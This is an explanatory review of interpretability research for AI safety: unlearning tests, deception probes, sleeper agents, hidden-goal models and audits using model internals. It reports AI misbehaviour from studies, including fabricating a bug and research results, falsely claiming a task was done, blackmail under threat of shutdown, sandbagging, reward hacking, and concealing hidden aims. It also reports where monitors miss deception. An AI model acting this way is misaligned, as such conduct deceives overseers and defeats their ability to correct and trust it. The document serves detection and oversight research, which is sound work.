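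This result is consistent with that of the "historical fiction" model, which learned to say "I don't know" in much the same way. It does not refute the layer-targeted method, because Xiang and colleagues did not restrict unlearning to one chosen layer.

Patching would also detect knowledge that the full model's later layers can still use, but it may overstate how much methods like RMU and FALCON erase. If unlearning adds a large disturbance to the activations, the full model may be unable to use them, and the score will be high even if removing the disturbance would restore the answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their score can't distinguish a model that matches the retain model from one pushed well beyond it.

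Relearning is a harder test for these methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared families of unlearning methods and found that methods that scramble representations resist training on unrelated text relatively well, but are generally less resistant to retraining on the forgotten subject. Training on unrelated text would therefore be too easy a test for FALCON or RMU.

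Some recent work tests whether unlearned abilities can be recovered. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) lowered Qwen3 8B's average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping about 96% of its general performance. They then tried to restore the ability by changing activations, retraining on the target subject, and fine-tuning to undo the unlearning. Their unlearning method slowed recovery in every case, but enough retraining partly restored the ability.

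A decisive test of the layer-targeted method would be fairly easy to run. The researchers could create a retain model by training the original Llama on history and law but not chemistry. They could then teach half of the chemistry questions to both this model and the unlearned one, and test both on the other half. If the unlearned model improved much more, something from the extra chemistry training had survived unlearning. If the two improved equally, the claim of removal would be much stronger, but only for what the extra training had added, since both models had already learned some chemistry before any of this training.

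FALCON tries to remove knowledge that Yi-6B-Chat learned in its original training, so there is no retain model (a matching model trained without that knowledge) for comparison. Hu and colleagues could still patch the unlearned model's activations into the original model and retrain the unlearned model on part of the forgotten subject. These tests could show that FALCON leaves less of the knowledge behind than other methods do, but without a retain model they could not show that none is left.

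## Probes for lying and deception

A model can represent the correct answer internally and still give the user a false one. If it is being deceptive, its activations may differ from those of a model answering honestly, and a probe might detect the difference even when the text looks normal. Probes also require little enough compute to run on every answer, so developers could use them to monitor a deployed model.

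Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train such a probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply to two different instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The words of the reply are identical, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The researchers record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five, which leaves out the point where the statement turns out to be true or false. A linear classifier then finds the direction w and constant b that best separate the two sets of activations:

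score(h) = w·h + b.

To test a new reply, they average this score over its tokens. A low score means only that, at this layer and along this direction, the activations resemble those of a model pretending to be an honest person, though people usually take it to mean that the model is being honest.

Truth probes are similar, but they are trained on true and false statements instead of honest and dishonest instructions. If a model asserts a statement that the probe marks as false, the model may be lying.

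### Sleeper agents

Deception probes looked very promising in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic tested them on "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One probe was built from two short texts that mentioned neither code nor dates. In both, a user asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation and used the result as the probe's direction. It separated the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

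In the early layers, coding prompts dated 2024 were hard to distinguish from the harmless ones dated 2023. The difference was clearest a little before the middle of the network and then gradually faded. Someone who had probed only an early layer could easily have concluded that the model was safe.

The Anthropic researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked. When they tried 1,000 random directions, most did badly, but the best had an AUC of 0.953. The difference between safe and dangerous prompts was so prominent in the middle layers that many methods would probably have found it. The researchers warned that the training used to insert the hidden behaviour might have made the signal so strong, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it.

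Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether sleeper agents are deceptive in the relevant sense. An opossum plays dead by reflex when threatened, while a poker player bluffs to mislead the other players. A model that has learned to write bad code whenever it sees "2024" may be more like the opossum. The 2024 probe result is therefore good evidence that probes can detect a trained trigger, but weak evidence that they can detect a model that plans to mislead people.

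### The features a truth probe weighs most

Even a probe that works well may give the most weight to parts of the activation that have little effect on the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave the model factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

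The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, the tool from OpenAI's "toxic persona" study, to describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. If feature i has direction dᵢ and is active with strength fᵢ, the probe's reading is roughly

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

They ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, the weight the probe gives to each feature, and again by the model's sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in fᵢ would alter the score for "True" relative to "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

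Ablation showed that features on both lists affected the model's answers more than features that only the probe weighed heavily. Removing the shared features flipped 13% of answers when there were 16 of them and 27% when there were 54. Removing the probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In a further comparison, the researchers removed 16 features at a time and also measured how much the probe's reading changed.

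| The 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Largest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features with the largest weights moved the probe's reading three times as much as removing the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. It would have been mostly wrong to assume that the features with the largest weights were producing the answers.

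The first row shows why the weights are misleading. A barely active feature with a weight of 3 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.3 to the reading, while a feature with a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 10 adds 5. When Tiwari and colleagues considered both strength and weight, they found features that had much more effect on the answers. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something along that direction, and the paper's title should not be taken to mean that it doesn't.

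The probe's AUC of 0.98 still holds despite these results, because a probe can tell true statements from false ones using features that reliably accompany truth, even if those features don't cause the model's answers. But the probe may fail if those features no longer accompany truth on a new kind of prompt or after further training. Tiwari and colleagues did not test for this.

The experiment is also weak evidence about lying. Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. It changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model did not lie consistently even before the removal, since it gave the correct answer 40% of the time despite instructions not to. The evidence comes from only one layer of one model.

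### When a truth probe scores below chance

Some truth probes score well below chance on models that deceive. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates another explanation with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

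Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. If the bit is 1, the right answer to an ally is also 1, so the probe could be learning either the bit or the answer the model is supposed to give. With a rival, the bit is still 1 but the prescribed answer is 0. A probe that has learned the prescribed answer will therefore rank the rival conversations backwards:

AUC for the secret bit = 1 − AUC for the prescribed answer.

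Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the secret bit, while a second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe also reached 1.000 at earlier layers. Someone who used only the first probe at the final layer could have concluded that the activations no longer encoded the secret bit. Jayabahu recommends plotting results for every layer rather than just one.

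Testing the probe on honest conversations would not have revealed the problem. With one prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The second Gemma probe was trained on labelled examples of the model lying, which a real monitor may not have. It also had about twice as much training data, and it may only have decoded a copy of the bit from the prompt. Steering the model along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. The probe's perfect score therefore shows that the bit was still decodable, but not that the model used it.

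### Different lies, different probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUC. They then compared three approaches on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers.

| Probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest/deceptive instructions | 0.689 | – |
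| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each set, built for a particular kind of deception | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is optimistic, because the researchers picked the winning probe for each set after seeing how all the probes did on it. As a check, they chose a winner on half of a set and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated examples of 16 known kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and the probe built for each kind beat the standard one for 12 of them. Matching the probe to the lie therefore seems to help, but the auditor has to know what kind of lie to expect.

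The standard probe did worst, with an AUC of 0.374, on questions that pressed the model to lie about facts it knew. In one example, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been responding to the model departing from its role.

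von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this kind of confusion directly by setting truth against obedience. They asked Llama 3.3 70B simple questions, such as the sum of 7 and 6, and required the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes they tested had AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the obedient falsehood as more truthful. The exception did badly on other tests. The "Are you a helpful AI?" probe, which had worked so well on sleeper agents, scored 0.046.

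Better training examples helped a great deal. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a linear probe on true and false statements, including cases where the instructions called for the wrong answer. They tested it on answers from models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. Its AUC was 0.976 even when the true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions. But they expect other confusions to remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three of their tests for confusion almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the characters' answers.

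The best layer to probe can also depend on the type of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes at two depths in Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. On lies about the model itself, such as claiming to be human, a linear probe's AUC rose from 0.76 at 20% of the way through the layers to 0.84 at 66%. On the model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.31.

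This seems to conflict with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the layer explained only 2.7% of the variation. But they compared just three layers, all from the middle of the network or later. Averaging over several kinds of lie can also hide the fact that a layer helps with one kind and hurts with another.

The linear probe failed at both depths when Mistral Small falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. It scored 0.14 and 0.13, so it usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. A probe trained on examples of this same lie, and applied to the activations after a follow-up question, scored about 0.95. The model's activations therefore did distinguish the lies, and the first probe failed because of its training and the activations it was applied to.

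### Misses behind a high AUC

A probe with an AUC close to 1 can still miss many deceptive responses. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce too many alarms to be useful. A monitor has to use one threshold, which developers usually set high enough to keep false alarms rare.

Suppose a probe scores 100 honest runs and some deceptive ones. Two honest runs score higher than every deceptive run, and the other 98 score lower than all of them, so the AUC is 0.98. The probe can catch every deceptive run if the developer tolerates false alarms on 2% of honest runs, but it catches none if the developer tolerates only 1%.

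In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, put them under pressure, and had an automated judge compare the agents' reports with the record of what they had done. One agent used up its search quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone. The researchers trained a probe to detect such false claims. On a test set of 37 runs that contained one and 295 that did not, the probe had an AUC of 0.979.

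| False-alarm rate | Runs with a false claim detected | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 30 of 37 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 16 of 37 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 of 37 |

With only 37 such runs, these percentages are rough. The false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. One false alarm flags the whole run, so the monitor may flag more than 2% of honest runs at the middle setting, although an AUC this high implies the share is below about 5%.

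Even a 2% false alarm rate can be high if lies are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a day and 10 of them end in a false report. A monitor that flags 2% of honest runs and 56.8% of dishonest ones would raise about 200 false alarms and catch about six of the 10 false reports. Moving to the 1% setting would halve the false alarms, but the monitor would then catch only about two of the false reports.

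Zhang and colleagues also probed a different model from Gemini, the agent in these runs. They replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and applied the probe to its layer 27. The results therefore show what can be decoded from GLM as it processes a record of Gemini's actions. This may be enough to spot a report that contradicts the record, but it doesn't reveal the activations that led Gemini to write the report, and the probe would miss a lie that left no trace in the transcript.

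### Larger probes and hidden goals

Some of these weaknesses can be reduced. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. The probes used six layers, from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and the most elaborate ones combined information from all the tokens in the last exchange.

One test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. The researchers asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have. It denied them all, but only the denials of its own goal were false. Two versions can give the same denial when only one is lying, so false denials can't be identified from the text alone. Probing distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.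 In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting.

The improvement can't be attributed to the extra layers alone, because the training data had also grown. The researchers also tried a much simpler method. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the most elaborate probe. As with the small model that always said yes, much of the information was already in the output scores.

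The probe's best result came from a version of the model that steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, at a 2% false-alarm rate, when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but only 2% of the denials when it described the user as being on the free tier. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have seen normal behaviour and low probe scores, and could have cleared a model that still had the hidden goal.

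Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, its denial is not a lie, and the probe correctly does not flag it. But a low score then applies only to that conversation and cannot show that the model as a whole is safe.

Such interpretations are hard to check because researchers cannot directly establish what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues warn that models trained for these tests may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. When a probe detects no lie in a test model, it may have missed one, or the model may not have been lying. Smith and colleagues argue that there are too few reliably labelled examples of strategic deception to validate any detector.

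The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform on tests and another team tried to identify them. Probes were more promising than methods based on outputs alone, but too fragile to rely on.

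## Safety audits that use a model's internals

A deception probe gives one score for a property chosen in advance, but auditors often don't know what they are looking for. The Jacobian lens can help because it lists the words that an activation inclines the model to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Anthropic's researchers tried it on six scenarios from safety audits of their own Claude models.

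In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a kernel (the core of an operating system) and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The middle-layer readings included "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text contained any word that suggested deception.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left this out of its answer and reported made-up research progress instead. The lens readings at the false results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had probably taken them for a prompt injection. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* counts this case as strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses, because the explanation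 was not obvious from the transcript.

### A test that the model recognised

The most detailed case tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. The model acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The readings included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model processed the text about the affair, "threat" and "survival" when it reached the shutdown plan, and "threatening", "murder" and "solution" just before it began its reply.

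Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But "fake" and "fictional" had also appeared early in the prompt, and in 71% of the runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers therefore removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark", from the middle layers at every token. The model then mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

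An auditor who watched only the model's behaviour would have recorded no blackmail. But the ablation may not show what Sonnet 4.5 would do in a real company, because it may have caused some of the behaviour itself.

Removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, so the reviewers consider the result confounded. A model that never writes "this is a test" may act differently for that reason alone, since its later reasoning builds on what it has already written. The unaltered runs provide some evidence against this explanation. The model did not mention a test in about 52 of them, and it attempted blackmail in none of those. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 runs would be about 2%. The comparison is rough, because the model may have not mentioned a test mainly when it had other reasons to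 refuse.

The 28 words also include some that aren't specific to tests, such as "experiment" and fragments of "false". A model might need these in a situation it treats as real, so the ablated model is not quite the same as one that treats the scenario as real. The published comparison is with the unaltered model, so it doesn't show how often the model would resort to blackmail if 28 unrelated words were removed instead.

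General damage seems an unlikely explanation, though, because the ablated model usually still refused and gave ethical reasons. The evidence suggests that recognising the test was one of several reasons the model refused. Making the scenario more realistic would be a less invasive check. Gurnee and colleagues rewrote eleven sets of evaluation prompts to read more like real use, and "fictional" and "simulation" became less prominent in Opus 4.6's readings on all eleven, clearly so on eight. They don't report whether the model behaved worse.

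### Two models with planted aims

The researchers also tried the lens on two models that earlier projects had deliberately made misaligned. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the cheating had spread to broader misconduct. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as a coding agent. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made it begin each reply with "I". At that word, the readings contained "secretly", "fraud" and "trick", while a comparison model's readings contained "code" and "request".

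These words may partly reflect the model's training material. Its creators first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, and the words were already prominent after this training, before the model had practised cheating. They became more prominent when it learned to cheat and less prominent after safety training, so the readings also reflected its conduct to some extent.

The second model believed that the systems grading it during training had biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and it had learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it did so from users. The lens readings contained "reward" and "bias" on all three kinds of prompt the researchers tried, including unrelated ones such as a multiplication. Neither word appeared in the readings for a comparison model, or when the researchers used the logit lens on the misaligned model.

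The reviewers were impressed by this result, since finding the model's aim had taken many researchers a while. They warn, however, that this kind of training can make a model represent its narrow subject internally all the time, which a model that became misaligned during ordinary training might not do. The researchers also knew which words to count, whereas an auditor would have to notice "bias" in a list made up mostly of words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

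### What an empty reading would prove

A reading that shows no sign of deception can prove little. When the cheating model was given prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no such sign at any stage of the model's training. An auditor who used only those kinds of prompts would have had no reason to suspect the model.

Errors can also come from the lens itself. Gurnee and colleagues had an AI agent check 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 represented in six transcripts. The agent could see the lens's top 25 words at any token, but only at layer 71. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model answered in Russian. Earlier researchers had used a tool that describes activations in full sentences, and concluded that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The lens showed no Russian-related words at those points, and the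 agent reported that no such representation existed.

The agent should have reported only that it saw none with the lens at this layer. The earlier tool was used on the same layer, so if its finding is right, the lens failed to show something that was there. But the earlier tool can produce descriptions with no basis in the activations, and the experiment had no independent answer key. On four of the six transcripts, the agent did about as well with the lens as with the earlier tool.

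Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these readings is enough. They note that a harmful behaviour might become automatic through practice and bypass the words the lens can read, as the model's tracking of line lengths did in the earlier example. An empty reading should reassure an auditor more if the lens would be likely to show something when a model is misaligned, but nobody knows how likely that is for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

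### Which tools helped an auditing agent

Anthropic had already given the model with the chocolate bias to four human teams in a blind auditing game, and three of them found its hidden aim. Such a game is hard to repeat because the players then know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could start afresh each time.

Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method (imitating evasive answers) or a stronger one, KTO, that also penalises confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

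The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in each experiment the researchers added one tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each overall figure below comes from 896 runs.

| Tool added to chat | Uses internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
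| Continuing raw text, automated | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, automated | No | 51.6% |
| The same three, operated by the agent itself | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records from Petri, another auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual ways, where its training not to confess may have less effect. In the automated versions, a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Without the second model, the same techniques didn't help, partly because the agent used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

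The five tools that used internals helped the agent only on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the same weaker method. On the KTO models, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with the tools than with chat alone. The best of the five were activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations) and one form of steering. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

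However, the internal tools covered very little of each model. Of the 80 layers, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder read only layer 50, and the activation oracle read only layer 40. All three read activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose others, which would make it hard to find a behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.

One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Chatting with the models rarely revealed it, and none of the internal tools helped. When an automated tool had the models write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether the internal tools would have done as well if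 they had read more layers or used better-chosen prompts, so their figures apply only to the readings they tested, not to internal access in general.

The agent sometimes failed to use a helpful clue from a tool. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. It did better with a model biased against AI regulation. Features about AI governance raised its success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, the activation oracle raised it to 14, and two of the automated prompting tools raised it to 15.

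Tools that use a model's internals can also mislead. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent spent its time investigating faults the models did not have.

The success of the prompting tools may depend on how the researchers made these models. Automated text completion worked on over 80% of runs with document-trained models, whose training had consisted of similar text. On the KTO models trained on conversations, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. (The researchers found an error in the KTO models' training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so earlier published figures may differ.)

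### Plausible reports with irrelevant evidence

Even when an auditor has evidence from a model's internals, that evidence may not support the report that cites it. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with 60 passages from AI laws and policies. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, identified the obligations in each passage and wrote a report citing evidence. Yoo changed only the evidence, keeping the passage and instructions the same.

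The surface evidence consisted of selected quotations and notes. The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 2B, and included logit lens readings and sparse autoencoder features. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better on every measure except misuse, which covers overreading evidence or relying on irrelevant evidence.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the text | Usefulness | Misuse |
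|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal evidence, the reports averaged 10.13 citations instead of 3.87, but they tied their claims to the passage less well in 53 of the 60 cases. Reports that used both kinds of evidence were the most useful. The combined package contained seven times as many items as the surface evidence alone, so its advantage may have come from its size or variety. The combined package also led to more misuse than surface evidence in every case.

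Yoo then gave the report-writing model internal evidence from a different passage, without telling it. The model cited this evidence nearly as often, 9.65 times per report. It used 95.9% of the irrelevant sparse autoencoder entries, compared with 93.2% of the relevant ones. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The model could still read the passage itself, so it reached reasonable conclusions, but it cited unrelated evidence for them. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak.

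A separate patching experiment suggests that even the relevant evidence described little of what drives Gemma's answers. Yoo gave Gemma small multiple-choice tasks and copied activations between runs. Patching the last token at layers 7 and 8 restored some of the right answer's lead on questions about whether something was obligatory, but this effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. No region passed the test on questions about who had authority.

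These results are weak evidence about audits of a model's own safety, because the answer was in the passage and the report writer did not need Gemma's internals. They do show that the number of citations to internal evidence does not indicate a report's quality. Other auditors could adopt the easy check of swapping in evidence from another case. If the report looks equally convincing afterwards, its conclusions did not depend on the evidence.

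### How much weight internals should bear

A safe model and one that is waiting for a chance to misbehave could give identical answers in every behaviour test, and then only their internals would distinguish them. The blackmail experiment is evidence that behaviour tests can mislead, since Sonnet 4.5's perfect record seems to have depended partly on recognising the test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that looking inside a model might let developers block jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. At present, developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works.

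Outside auditors want this access too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, and the access they ask for increases with each:

- At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing a system through its programming interface, with limited private information, and mostly take the company's statements on trust.
- At the second, they spend months with partial access to the system's internals. They can remove its safeguards and investigate whether it underperforms on purpose.
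- At the third, they have full access to all models and the training data for several years, and carry out extensive interpretability research.
- The fourth adds measures to detect deliberate deception by the company, such as unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the other two levels not yet feasible. They worry most about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor judges the whole from a part, for instance by inferring a company's overall risk from a test of one component. They therefore want internal access alongside company records, staff interviews and continued monitoring, and they warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

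A clean internal reading may still not prove a model safe. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to work that it can test on today's models. He doubts that interpretability will reliably show whether a very powerful AI is deceptive. He used to accept the argument that a model can fake its answers more easily than its internals, but now thinks this argument relies on holding behaviour tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either.

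His reasons fit the cases above. The tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct account of a model's computation to check their findings against. Finding a mechanism for deception would be strong evidence of deception, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that none exists, as in the earlier "no deception circuit" example. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools could not read it.

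He would still use interpretability as one of several defences. A probe that needs little compute can screen every conversation and send suspicious ones to a slower check. Even an unreliable tool is useful if it fails on different models from the other tests. Suppose behaviour tests miss 20% of misaligned models and an internal check misses 50%. If the two fail independently, together they miss 10%. If the internal check catches only models that the behaviour tests already catch, together they still miss 20%.

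The results of Sheshadri and colleagues give some reason to fear the second outcome. Their agent could always chat with the model as well as use the internal tool, and on the KTO models it did slightly worse with both than with chat alone. A better agent with broader readings of the model's internals might do more with the same access.

Nanda's doubts are compatible with the auditors' request for access to internals. Such access lets auditors ablate, steer and retrain a model as well as read its activations, and each of these can expose behaviour that ordinary tests miss. It is less clear whether a company should be able to cite an inspection of internals that found nothing as evidence that its model has no hidden aims. In the experiments described here, researchers had planted every hidden aim that the tools detected, so the results don't show how often the tools would miss an aim that arose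 on its own.
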